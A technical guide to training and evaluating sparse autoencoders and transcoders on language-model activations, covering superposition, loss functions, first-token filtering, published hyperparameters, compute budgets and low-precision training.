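# Training and evaluating sparse autoencoders and transcoders in practice

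## What sparse autoencoders and transcoders are

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reads the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, and rebuilds that activity from a short list of active units. A transcoder has the same form, but it reads the input to one part of the model and predicts that part's output. Both are tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for one recognisable concept, such as Arabic script or a closing bracket, so that a person can see which concepts are active when the model processes text.

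### Activations, the residual stream and MLP blocks

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Any intermediate vector in the model is an *activation*. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the main path through the model as a *residual stream*, which is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's stream to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately. The MLP block multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back to the stream. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications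 are the block's *neurons*.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 MLP blocks have written to the stream, so 100 neurons have contributed for every dimension.

An SAE can read from any of these places. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained separate SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of two small Qwen3 models.

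### Superposition

Researchers first tried to interpret neurons one at a time. Some neurons track a single thing, but many, called *polysemantic* neurons, respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a one-layer language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The residual stream is even harder to interpret one coordinate at a time. Rotating the stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything.

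The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction instead of its own neuron. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the model represents. In *d* dimensions, only *d* directions can be mutually perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *d*. The drawback is interference, because an active feature looks like slight activity in every feature whose direction is not quite perpendicular to it.

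In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in tiny networks that had to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 causes a false reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on each of the other two. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias can remove the positive ones. Serious errors arise mainly when several features are active at once, which rarely happens if features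 are sparse. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the condition as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

It is less certain that this carries over to real language models, and "Toy Models of Superposition" calls the matter very unclear. Superposition is also not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken's team tried to train models without superposition and still got polysemantic neurons, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose that four equally common, mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token, and that one on-off neuron carries all the information. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts A perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for A or B, the model always guesses between two features, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training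 favours the polysemantic neuron. The team stopped trying to build models without such neurons and turned to decomposing the activations of ordinary models.

### Latents and features

The word *feature* has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three candidates: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, and a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. It tentatively favors the last. Many papers also use "feature" for the units of the SAE, which confuses what researchers are looking for with what the SAE has learned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that researchers often call these units *latents* instead. In that usage, a latent is a unit of the trained dictionary, and "feature" is reserved for something in the language model, whether or not anyone has found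 it.

A latent can be specific to a concept without firing on every instance of it. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent that fires on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, so the latent is quite specific. In their sampled examples, however, it did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different latent fired.

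### The encoder, the decoder and the objective

If activations really are sums of a few feature directions, one way to look for those directions is to learn a dictionary that can rebuild any activation from a few entries. An SAE does this with an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

- $x$ is the activation, a vector of $d$ numbers, and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction.
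- $z$ holds the values of the $m$ latents. A latent fires when its value is above zero. The number $m$ is the width of the dictionary, normally much larger than $d$.
- $W_{\text{enc}}$ is an $m \times d$ matrix. Its row $i$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$, which decides when the latent fires.
- $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a $d \times m$ matrix. Its column $i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, which the latent adds to the output in proportion to its value.
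- $b_{\text{enc}}$ has one number per latent and shifts the point at which it fires. $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant vector that the encoder subtracts and the decoder puts back. Some versions leave out the subtraction.
- $\sigma$ is the activation function, which sets most latents to zero.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z)$$

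The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second term, $S(z)$ measures how much latent activity the reconstruction used, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss penalizes that activity. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without any pressure towards sparsity, an SAE could reconstruct its input without separating anything meaningful.

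In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) fixed each dictionary direction to length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction, for example by doubling the length of the directions and halving the latent values. They also used the same matrix for the encoder and decoder, which halved memory use. Sharing the matrix did no harm on residual-stream activations but did some harm on MLP activations.

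Classical dictionary learning offers stronger algorithms than the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE partly because it can be trained on billions of examples, and partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE has much the same architecture as an MLP block, so it can separate features about as well as the block can.

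### A worked example

Suppose an activation is $x = (2.0,\ 0.1,\ -1.0)$ and a dictionary has six latents, with one decoder direction pointing each way along each axis. The encoder directions equal the decoder directions, $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero, every entry of $b_{\text{enc}}$ is −0.2, and $\sigma$ is a ReLU.

| Latent | Direction | Before the ReLU | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
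| 2 | (−1, 0, 0) | −2.0 − 0.2 = −2.2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1, 0) | −0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, 0, 1) | −1.0 − 0.2 = −1.2 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, 0, −1) | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.8 |

Two of the six latents fire. The decoder returns 1.8 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 0, −1) = (1.8, 0, −0.8), and the squared error is 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.09. If $S(z)$ is the sum of the latent values, here 2.6, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the loss is 0.09 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.39.

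If the encoder biases are set to zero, latent 3 also fires, at 0.1. The reconstruction becomes perfect, but the latent values add up to 3.1 and the loss rises to 1.55, so at this value of $\lambda$ the sparser, less accurate version has the lower loss. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the version with three latents has the lower loss, 0.31 compared with 0.35 for two. The researcher's choice of $\lambda$ therefore determines whether the lower-loss version represents the small component as signal or leaves it out.

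Four methods of enforcing sparsity are common in the literature. A ReLU with an L1 penalty, as in the example, zeroes negative values and penalizes the sum of the rest. TopK keeps the *k* largest latents for each token and zeroes the others, so it needs no sparsity penalty. BatchTopK selects the largest latents across a whole batch, keeping an average of *k* per token but allowing some tokens more than others. JumpReLU keeps a latent's value if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent and zeroes it otherwise, usually with a penalty on L0, the number of latents that fire.

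### From autoencoder to transcoder

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model but not the computation that produced them. Sharkey and colleagues count this among the method's basic limits. A transcoder partly addresses it by changing what the encoder reads and what the decoder is trained to match.

| Dictionary | The encoder reads | The decoder has to match |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | an activation | the same activation |
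| Transcoder | the input to an MLP block | the output of that block |
| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) | the input to the MLP block at each layer | the outputs of that block and all later ones |

In the equations, $x$ becomes the block's input, the block's output $y$ replaces $x$ in the loss, and the encoder no longer subtracts $b_{\text{dec}}$, which is now a bias for the output. Each latent links a condition on the input to an effect on the output, and the dictionary can replace the MLP block. A latent's encoder direction applies to the input and its decoder direction to the output, so there is no longer a reason to make them equal.

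A CLT has a set of latents $z^{k}$ at every layer $k$, and each set has a separate decoder for its own layer and for every layer above. The prediction for the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up the contributions from all layers up to that one:

$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,k \to \ell}\, z^{k} + b_{\text{dec}}^{\,\ell}$$

The reconstruction loss sums the errors over all layers. A 12-layer model needs 12 decoders with ordinary transcoders and 78 with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The extra decoders let one latent represent a feature that several successive layers would otherwise each represent separately.

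### The missing ground truth

Cunningham and colleagues state the underlying assumption that each activation is a sparse sum of unknown feature vectors, $x_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, g_j$. A good dictionary has a latent close to every $g_j$. Researchers can check this on synthetic data, where they choose the $g_j$ themselves, and both experiments and theory show that an L1 penalty can recover the $g_j$ in that setting. In a real model, nobody knows the $g_j$ or how many there are. The training loss measures sparse reconstruction, and it can improve without the latents becoming more interpretable or more faithful to the model, which are the properties researchers want.

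This can happen in the six-latent example. Suppose that latent 1 stands for French and latent 6 for legal language, and that the model represents these two features separately but they often occur together. Training turns latent 2, which was idle, into a "French legal text" latent with direction (2, 0, −1)/√5. On the same activation, with the same bias, it fires at 2.04 and leaves a squared error of 0.05. If latents 1 and 6 do not fire on such text, which separate encoder weights make possible, the loss at $\lambda = 0.5$ is 0.05 + 1.02 = 1.07, well below 1.39. The new dictionary is sparser and more accurate, but it contains a latent for a combination that the model does not represent as a unit. Its "French" latent also no longer fires on all French text, a failure called *absorption*.

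*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes an extreme case. An infinitely wide dictionary that activates only one latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each possible vector, but it would reveal no structure.

In most of machine learning, a test loss shows whether a method works. Bricken and colleagues looked for an equivalent for sparse autoencoders but found nothing satisfactory. They tried a measure of total information, but dictionaries with hundreds of active latents per token could score better on it than sparser ones. They relied instead on inspecting latents by hand, measuring how often latents activate, tracking reconstruction error, and using toy models with known features.

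Some evidence for latents comes from outside the training objective. Switching off the Arabic latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, even though training never uses a latent's effect on the model's predictions. A dictionary for a second transformer, which differed only in its random seed, also contained an Arabic latent, and the two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91. Results like these support particular latents but don't show how many features the dictionary missed.

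### A short history

Sparse dictionary learning is older than language models, and Cunningham and colleagues trace their method to work by Olshausen and Field in 1997. Their own paper, published in September 2023, applied SAEs to Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters. A month later, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic split the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into as many as 131,072 latents. In 2024 researchers trained much larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained one with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million still fired, and Gao's team at OpenAI trained one with 16 million on the activations of GPT-4. That year Dunefsky and colleagues also introduced transcoders for language models, and Gemma Scope provided open SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 2 models. In 2025 Anthropic researchers used CLTs for *circuit tracing*, which graphs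 how latents influence one another and the output on a single prompt. It is still hard to get from such graphs to an account of the whole model. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue that a central obstacle is "interference weights", a side effect of superposition in the connections between features. In 2026 two groups, including He and colleagues, released open SAEs for Qwen models.

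## Preparing the activations and setting up a first run

### Released dictionaries

Before training a dictionary, a researcher should check whether a suitable one already exists. By late 2026, several groups had trained SAEs for whole families of open language models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides more than 400 for Google's Gemma 2 models, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers Gemma 3 with both SAEs and transcoders. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, and *Llama Scope* (2024) covers Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. SAEs have also been trained on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, but He and colleagues, who trained them, only promise in their paper to release the weights "in the coming months".

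| Set | Language models | Where the SAEs read |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, some layers of 27B | every layer and sublayer of the two smaller models |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | every layer and sublayer |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | every layer and sublayer |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B-A3B | the residual stream at every layer |
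| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, part of 8B | the residual stream, MLP output and attention output (8B: residual stream, layers 0 to 8) |

A sublayer is a layer's attention or MLP block. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page has the few lines of code needed to load a dictionary with SAELens, an open-source library.

Released dictionaries don't fit every project. Most of Gemma Scope and nearly all of Qwen-Scope are for base models, so a study of a fine-tuned assistant may need a new dictionary, or at least a check that the old one still reconstructs well. Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream, so it doesn't suit a study of what a single MLP or attention block contributes. The Qwen Team also trained on private text, so outsiders can't repeat the training or look up how often a concept appeared in the training data. A project that compares training methods, or needs a width or sparsity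 level missing from the release, has to train its own dictionaries.

### The layer and the text

To collect training data, the researcher runs the language model on ordinary text and saves the activation at one place in the model for every token. Interpretability code calls this place a *hook point*, for example the residual stream just before block 8. Layer numbering is a common source of mistakes, because the Qwen Team counts layers from 1 while He and colleagues count from 0. Also, the stream just before block 8 is the same vector as the stream just after block 7.

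Gao and colleagues looked for a layer late enough to contain many features but not yet specialised for predicting the next token. They chose layer 8 of 12 in GPT-2 small and a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Results looked worse in early trials on the last layer of GPT-2 small. No single layer was best in a sweep across layers, since simple token patterns explained the latents of earlier layers better, while later layers recovered known concepts better. Earlier layers also needed noticeably more training tokens. The best learning rate changed with layer and site but stayed within a factor of two, so a rate tuned at one layer is a fair starting point for another.

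The residual stream suits questions about what the model represents at a given depth, while the MLP and attention outputs suit questions about which part of the model added that information. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that replacing attention outputs with their reconstructions generally harmed the model's predictions more than doing the same with MLP outputs or the residual stream.

Most groups report which training text they used without testing alternatives. For example, He and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and other groups have used the Pile, OpenWebText or WikiText. A dictionary can only learn concepts that occur in its training text, so a study of chat behaviour or code needs text of that kind. Sequence length also matters. Gao and colleagues cut their text into 64-token pieces and list this as a limitation, because the most interesting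 behaviour of GPT-4 may need more context.

### Dropping first tokens and other extreme activations

In most models, a few tokens have activations many times larger than the rest, and the first token of a sequence is usually one of them. Each attention head's weights over the tokens it can see must sum to 1, and a head with nothing useful to read puts most of its weight on one of these large-activation tokens, called an *attention sink*.

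A squared-error loss gives first tokens far more weight than other tokens because their norms are so large. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (chanind-goodfire, 2026), a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports first-token norms 54.84 times the ordinary norm in Qwen2.5-3B and 13.72 times in Gemma-2-2b. A first token in Qwen therefore has the squared norm of about 3,000 ordinary tokens. It makes up about 75% of the total squared norm in a 1,024-token sequence and about 96% in a 128-token sequence. For Gemma, the shares are about 16% and 60%.

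*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examines the consequences in TopK SAEs with *k* = 64, trained on ten models. In the middle layers, the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. On the extreme tokens of GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents pointed partly along this direction, which left almost no capacity for anything else. Many combinations of latents can reproduce one direction equally well, so each random seed produced a different combination. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal most increased the model's loss had no close counterpart in a second run. Among 50 latents chosen at random, at most about 27 would lack one.

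Extreme tokens also inflate the reconstruction score. Let $w$ be the share of variance along the dominant direction. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU, the squared error divided by the variance of the target) then splits into two parts:

$$\text{FVU} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1 - w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

The SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the error in that direction adds almost nothing, and the total is about $(1-w)$ times the error on everything else. In Qwen-2.5-7B, $1/(1-w)$ is about 890. The SAE left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained, but that is only 33%/890, or about 0.04%, of the total variance, so the standard score was 99.96% explained.

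The simplest remedy is to drop the first token of every sequence before training. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the dominant direction's share of variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7% because extreme activations also occur at other positions. Filtering out activations with very large norms removes these too. The Qwen Team did this but did not publish the cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on the released Qwen-Scope SAEs. At the early and middle layers they tested, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of activations. Filtering reduced the error outside the dominant direction from between 92 and 220 times the total FVU to about 1.03 times.

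A reasonable procedure for a first run is therefore:

1. Drop the first position of every sequence, and drop special tokens wherever they occur. Document separators in the middle of a sequence can also have very large activations.
2. Compute the median norm on a sample of the remaining tokens, and drop every activation above 10 times that value. A cutoff of 20 would keep first tokens like Gemma's if the first step missed any.
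3. Record the share of tokens removed. If it is much more than 1%, the filter is removing ordinary text.

A dictionary trained on filtered activations never learns to reconstruct the tokens that were removed, and these tokens matter for the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues found that replacing the first token's activation with its reconstruction damaged predictions more than replacing other tokens' activations, even though the first token's reconstruction had a lower relative error. Anyone who filters in training should therefore leave the original activations in place at the filtered positions when using the dictionary. When He and colleagues steer a model with a latent, they similarly add its direction at every position except the first.

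Delisle and Tan propose an alternative that keeps all the tokens. They subtract each activation's component along the dominant direction, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back to the output. Compared with a standard SAE at the same *k*, this cut the error outside the dominant direction by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. Their SAEs had only four latents per dimension and were trained on only 5 million tokens of WikiText, so the gain may differ at larger scale. The scoring problem also appears in released dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction is typically about 2.1 times the total FVU, compared with 1.02 to 1.05 times in Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs.

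### Shuffling and scaling

Neighbouring tokens in a document have similar activations, so a batch of consecutive tokens covers few topics. The usual solution is a buffer that the program fills with activations from many documents, draws random batches from, and refills as it empties. A buffer of 2¹⁹ tokens (about 524,000) takes 2.4 GB if each activation has 2,304 dimensions stored as 16-bit numbers.

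The next step is to scale the activations. In January 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team multiplied the whole dataset by one constant so that the average norm equaled the square root of the activation's dimension (Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025, *Circuits Updates*). The paper writes this as √*n*, which is √*d* in the notation used above for the encoder and decoder. For 2,304 dimensions the target is 48, so if the average norm is 120, the constant is 0.4. A typical coordinate then has a size of about 1.

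Scaling the activations by a constant is meant to give the same sparsity coefficient the same effect in different models. If all activations double in size, the squared error of an equally good reconstruction quadruples but an L1 penalty only doubles, so the penalty is half as strong relative to the error. The constant should be computed from the filtered data, because a single first token at 54.84 times the ordinary norm raises the average norm by about 5% in a 1,024-token sequence and by about 42% in a 128-token sequence.

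After training, multiplying $W_{\text{enc}}$ by the constant $c$ and dividing $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ by $c$ lets users feed in unscaled activations.

Gao and colleagues instead normalise each token separately. They subtract the mean of the vector's coordinates and scale the vector to length 1, so every token has equal weight and a first token can no longer dominate. But the dictionary then cannot represent differences in norm, and the user has to repeat the normalisation on every new activation. Normalising also changes the scores. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found that error outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the total FVU in the original activation space but only 1.03 times in the normalised space. FVU figures are comparable only if they come from the same space and the same tokens.

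### Storing activations or recomputing them

The program can run the language model alongside the SAE and discard each activation after use, or it can run the model once and store the activations on disk. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) support both options in *CLT-Forge*, their library for cross-layer transcoders, and recommend the first for quick experiments or when disk space is short. Writing the activations to disk takes extra time at the start, but this option is faster overall if training reuses each activation enough times.

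Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training one takes about six. Running the first half of a two-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 2 billion operations per token, about the same as training an SAE with 340 million parameters. Recomputing the activations for every run roughly doubles the arithmetic, which matters little for a single run but a lot for a sweep of twenty runs at the same layer.

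The main drawback of caching is the disk space it takes, especially for a CLT, which needs activations from every layer. Draye and colleagues estimated about 20 TB for 300 million tokens of Llama-3.2-1B. They reduced this to about 4 TB by storing each number as an 8-bit integer and compressing the files with zstd, a general-purpose compression program. Elsewhere they give the best compression ratio as 3.6, which would leave 5.6 TB, so it is safer to plan for that much.

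The 8-bit version introduced a 12.5% error into the activations, which matters because the dictionary's own error may be of similar size. The scheme also uses one scale factor per layer within each stored chunk, so a single extreme activation reduces the precision of all the other values that share it, which is another reason to filter before storing.

### Published settings

The next table compares four sets of training choices. The Anthropic column comes from Conerly and colleagues, the OpenAI column from Gao and colleagues, and the Alibaba column from He and colleagues. The Goodfire column gives the standard configuration of Goodfire's precision test.

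| Setting | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alibaba | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | varies | 2,048 to 16 million | 16K and 65K | 32,768 |
| Batch size in tokens | 32,768 | 131,072 | 20,480 | 4,096 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁴ by default | from a sweep | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Learning-rate schedule | linear decay to zero over the last 20% | constant | linear warmup over 1,000 steps | decay over the last 20% |
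| Adam β₁, β₂ | 0.9, 0.999 | 0.9, 0.999 | 0, 0.999 | 0.9, 0.999 |
| Adam ε | – | 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | – |
| Gradient clipping | norm of 1 | on GPT-4 only | – | – |
| Decoder norm | free, but included in the penalty | reset to 1 after each step | – | starts at 0.1; latent values rescaled by it |

Nearly everyone uses the Adam optimiser, which keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. The two β values set how slowly the averages change, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Gradient clipping scales down any gradient whose norm exceeds a set limit. *Training SAEs*, a practitioner's guide by Stevens from November 2025, reports that Google increased the learning rate along a cosine curve over the first 1,000 steps. Stevens skips mean-centring because $b_{\text{dec}}$ can learn the mean.

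Settings given in steps transfer poorly between recipes with different batch sizes. Training on 500 million tokens takes about 122,000 steps at a batch size of 4,096 and about 3,800 at 131,072. A warmup of 1,000 steps is less than 1% of the first run and 26% of the second.

Weight initialisation also differs. Conerly and colleagues draw each decoder weight uniformly between −1/√*d* and 1/√*d*, which for 2,304 dimensions is ±0.021 and gives each direction a length of about 0.58. For an SAE, the encoder starts as the decoder's transpose multiplied by *d*/*m*, where *m* is the width. If every latent passed its value unchanged, the first output would be about a third of the input at any width. They set the encoder bias separately to guard against dead latents. Gao and colleagues start each latent with a random decoder direction of length 1 and an encoder direction that points the same way. Stevens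 suggests building the starting directions partly from real activations. He reports that Anthropic recommends a blend of 80% data and 20% random numbers for SAEs but 40% data for a related type of dictionary, and concludes that no single ratio suits every case.

### Which choices the groups tested

Gao and colleagues ran the most controlled comparisons, mainly on GPT-2 small:

- Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose substantially reduced the error. Their special scaling of the encoder had no effect or did slight harm.
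- Resetting the decoder directions to length 1 gave a slight improvement. With TopK it is optional, since there is no penalty for the SAE to evade.
- Different batch sizes reached the same final loss once the other settings were right. They chose 131,072 to spread the work over many processors.
- Learning-rate decay did not consistently reduce the tokens needed for convergence, and tuning the β values brought no major benefit. A moving average of the weights let training tolerate slightly higher learning rates.
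- Gradient clipping was necessary on GPT-4 at higher learning rates. It affected results at a fixed compute budget but not at convergence.
- The largest learning rate that still converged fell in proportion to 1/√*m*.

The last result helps to adjust the learning rate for a different width. Going from 32,768 to 73,728 latents multiplies the width by 2.25, so the learning rate should fall by a factor of 1.5. Goodfire's 3 × 10⁻⁴ becomes 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is Anthropic's default. The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, since the two recipes also differ in batch size and activation function.

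Conerly and colleagues state that they did not extensively test their decisions, and they ask readers to treat their notes like remarks at a lab meeting. They chose a batch size of 32,768 because they believe it is below the *critical batch size*, beyond which larger batches no longer reduce the number of steps proportionally. They report no comparisons for their 20% decay or their clipping threshold. Similarly, He and colleagues list one set of optimiser settings for all their SAEs. These settings evidently work, but that does not show that each one is necessary.

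Decoder normalisation resets each decoder direction to length 1, which cancels any change in its length, but Adam's running averages still accumulate the part of the gradient that would cause that change. Gao and colleagues therefore remove that part from the gradient before each step. The code also has to normalise along the right axis. Stevens's equations put each latent's direction in a column of the decoder matrix, but his sample code normalises rows, which is right only if the program stores the matrix transposed, as many do. Printing the lengths of a few decoder directions after the first step is enough to check the axis.

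### Conmy's ranking from 2023

An early attempt to rank these choices is Arthur Conmy's *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* (2023). Conmy trained SAEs on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer and judged them by L0 and loss recovered. The second measure compares the model's loss with the SAE's output in place against its loss with the activation set to zero. He ranked five components, most important first:

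1. The width of the dictionary.
2. Resampling, which restarts dead latents during training.
3. A learning-rate warmup over 1,000 steps, from a tenth of the full rate, both at the start and after each resampling.
4. The learning rate itself. Lower rates seemed to end with more active latents and no better loss recovered, so he used 1.2 × 10⁻³.
5. Shuffling, which he marked as possibly unimportant.

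The last entry surprised him because he normally shuffled activations in a buffer of 2¹⁹ tokens and expected training to become much worse without it. Three SAEs trained without the buffer appeared better than his best shuffled ones, even though he had stopped training them earlier. He checked that his training and test data were separate and found no explanation.

Conmy said he did not recommend abandoning shuffling. He had written the post quickly, without looking for flaws in his findings. Most runs used only about 245 million tokens, compared with 20 billion in Anthropic's work on a one-layer model, and he stopped many early. His test set was small, and L0 and loss recovered do not measure whether latents are interpretable. From an early result on another model, he could not tell whether shuffling helped.

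His sequences were also only 128 tokens long, so an unshuffled batch of 4,096 tokens still mixed 32 sequences, and his data loader had already shuffled the documents. With 1,024-token sequences, the same batch would contain only four. His result therefore gives little reason to skip shuffling in a modern run, where a buffer takes a few gigabytes. The middle of the ranking is also out of date, because recent recipes mostly prevent dead latents by other means. Width still matters for reconstruction, but its effect on other measures is less clear. In Goodfire's test, scores for detecting known concepts stayed between 0.775 and 0.792 as the width grew from 32,768 to 524,288 latents, a range too small for the benchmark to resolve.

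### A budget for one run

Suppose a researcher wants to train an SAE for one layer of Gemma-2-2b on 500 million tokens. The model's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and the SAE will have 32 latents for each dimension.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 32 × 2,304 | 73,728 latents |
| Parameters | 2 × 2,304 × 73,728, plus biases | about 340 million |
| Weights, gradients and Adam's two averages | 340 million × 4 numbers × 4 bytes | about 5.4 GB |
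| One copy of the latent values for a batch | 4,096 × 73,728 × 4 bytes | about 1.2 GB |
| Cache in 16-bit numbers | 500 million × 2,304 × 2 bytes | about 2.3 TB |
| Training steps | 500 million ÷ 4,096 | about 122,000 |

The 5.4 GB is a minimum because training also keeps several arrays as large as the latent values, and these can take more memory than the parameters. At 262,144 latents on the same model, the parameter calculation gives 18 GiB, but Goodfire measured a peak of 49.57 GiB. If memory grows in proportion to width, the 73,728-latent SAE needs about 14 GiB, which many graphics cards have.

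Goodfire's larger SAE took 0.1787 seconds per step on an H100, a data-centre graphics card. At that speed, 122,000 steps take about six hours, and the smaller SAE should take less. Storing the activation cache is harder than providing the compute, so recomputing activations makes sense for a single run of this size.

Five hundred million tokens are enough to test whether the pipeline works, but probably too few for full convergence. In a sweep by Gao and colleagues over widths from 2,048 to 65,536, convergence took between 0.6 and 7.9 billion tokens, depending on the width and learning rate. The number of tokens grew roughly as the width to the power 0.6, so doubling the width requires about 50% more tokens.

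A still smaller pilot can first catch mistakes such as a wrong hook point, a missing filter or a learning rate that makes training diverge. Delisle and Tan stored only 5 million activations and drew batches from them for 20,000 steps, so training used each activation about 16 times. For Gemma-2-2b, a cache of that size takes 23 GB. A pilot of this size is not much use for studying rare concepts, which hardly occur in 5 million tokens.

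### Training in low precision

At larger widths, memory becomes the limit, and one way to use less of it is to store numbers in fewer bits. Goodfire compared eleven combinations of precision for the weights, the matrix multiplications and Adam's running averages, using one layer each of Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-3B, with 32,768 latents and 500 million tokens per run. Goodfire left first tokens and special tokens out of training, then measured reconstruction error on only those tokens. The table gives the results for first tokens in Gemma-2-2b.

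| Weights | Adam's averages | Error relative to full 32-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 32-bit | 0.99 |
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 1.22 |
| 16-bit | 8-bit integer, stochastic rounding | 2.10 |
| 16-bit | 8-bit integer | 23.5 |
| 16-bit | 4-bit integer | 24.4 |
| 16-bit | 8-bit floating point | 65.7 |

Storing the weights in 16 bits therefore does almost no harm, while Adam's averages are much more sensitive to lower precision. The first two rows come from single runs and the others from three seeds each. Stochastic rounding rounds a number up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. An update 0.3 times the size of the smallest representable change is rounded up to that change 30% of the time instead of always being rounded to zero, so small updates are right on average. Stochastic rounding added about 1.6% to the time per training step and used no extra memory.

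Standard benchmarks did not reveal the problem. Across 113 tasks that test whether latents can detect known concepts, 8-bit averages lowered Gemma's score by 0.0027, less than the difference between two identical runs. The failure affects only people who change the activations at first tokens, so anyone who replaces the activation at every position will encounter it in every sequence.

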